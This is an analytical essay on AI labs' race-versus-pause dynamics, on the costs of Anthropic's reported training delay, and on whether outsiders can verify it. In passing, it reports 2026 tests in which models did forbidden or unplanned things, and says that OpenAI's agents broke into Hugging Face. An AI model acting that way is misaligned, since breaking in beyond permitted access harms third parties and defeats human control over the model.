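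Any significant loss of revenue from the delay will come later. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, so its sales in late 2027 will depend largely on models it has yet to train. For a rough upper estimate, suppose that revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45 percent a quarter, that all of this growth comes from new models, and that the delay pushes every later model back by six weeks. Revenue at any given date would then be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. The loss will be smaller if Anthropic can make up the lost time or if customers stay with the models they have, but it could be larger if customers leave for a rival and don't return.

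### How well the predictions fit

| Prediction | Observation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| No lone cap where racing is the only equilibrium | No lab paused after the 2023 letter. In 2026 Anthropic postponed a training run alone. | Fits 2023, but so does a stag hunt. In 2026 either racing was not the only equilibrium or the delay was too small to count. |
| Restraint when the perceived hazard jumps | OpenAI and Anthropic held back after the incidents of summer 2026. Google kept releasing models. | Good for two labs, doubtful for the third |
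| Rivals that don't reciprocate gain | ChatGPT overtook the unreleased Claude. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos. Google rose in one ranking during Anthropic's delay. | Fits the first two, which were delayed releases. Too early to tell for the third. |
| Short pauses, not lasting caps | Two weeks, several weeks and at least six weeks | Fits, but repairs and ordinary project delays are short too |

The second prediction fits these events best. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. From July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reported tests in which their models did things the developers had not planned or had forbidden. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay followed within months, after years in which neither company had announced anything similar.

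Google had the same kind of warning and released four models in about five weeks. Its releases don't show how fast it was training, so it may have slowed down in private. If it did not slow down, one possible explanation is the Subversion region of Roussel and colleagues' model, where a distant laggard races while the leader pauses. Siegler described Google in August as having fallen behind again.

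Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also requires a follower to race until it catches up, so a follower that intends to join a slowdown behaves the same as one that intends to win until it draws level. If Gemini 4 Neon really has brought Google to the front, Google's behavior over the next few months will reveal more about its intentions than its behavior over the last few.

The summer's incidents also make it hard to tell whether labs were responding to each other. A lab that slows down after its rival does may be reciprocating, or it may have been frightened by the same news. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, every lab learned something about the danger of its own agents. Anthropic might have postponed its training run even if OpenAI had never paused. To show reciprocity, one lab would have to slow down without any new incident, and a second lab would then have to do the same.

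Incidents also make it harder to measure how much a pause sets a company back. After a serious breach, a company loses staff time to repairs and may lose customers who no longer trust it. An outsider can't separate those losses from the ones the pause caused. No breach prompted Anthropic's delay, but measuring its effect would still require knowing how the company would have done had it begun training in November, which nobody can observe. There have also been too few leading labs and pauses to estimate the effect by averaging over similar cases.

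### Can anyone check Anthropic's delay?

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's slowdown, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day rule has the same weakness. It exempts safety work, so Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and no outsider has confirmed that it observes the wait. To support its case, Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's own remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

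The same critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was. A move "from November to January" could mean a delay of anywhere from under 5 weeks to 13 weeks, depending on the dates, and "at least six weeks" rules out only the shortest of these.

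Critics also doubt Anthropic's motive for the delay, which the company described as a business risk before it sold its shares and as a safety measure afterwards. Both descriptions can be true, because a delay can make a company safer and still cost it money, and the law requires a prospectus to emphasize the financial risk. Tech Trenches adds that the company's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising, but admits that this doesn't prove anyone timed them.

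In August, Siegler listed some less noble reasons that cynics gave for the labs' caution: the labs wanted to control their spending before going public, or they had run out of computing power. The first doesn't fit Anthropic's delay well. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and it owes most of that whether or not it uses them, so leaving them idle would save very little. A shortage of computing power is harder to dismiss, since Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more than it has ordered. A company in that position might be glad to postpone a huge training run and use the chips to serve customers instead.

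On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. He also concludes that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic will pace frontier development only if the whole industry does. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a delay and a waiting period that apply to Anthropic alone. Either the company had become more willing to act alone, or it considered these steps too small to count as pacing. The second explanation is more likely because the steps are small.

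Amodei answers such doubts by pointing to Anthropic's record. In October he listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer, including the Mythos restriction and biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. In his November essay, he repeated that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Most of the known examples concern what Anthropic sold and to whom, so they are weak evidence that it would give up a lead in capability.

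The company's better answer is that it has begun to give outsiders access. An evaluator with an employee's access could record the day pretraining starts and check the logs for jobs that used a new model during its first 14 days. The November date is harder to confirm afterwards, but METR's researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, when the schedule for November must have existed and the company was deciding to change it. They were there to measure how fast Anthropic was developing, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If they saw the original schedule, Anthropic could settle the question of length by letting them publish one date.
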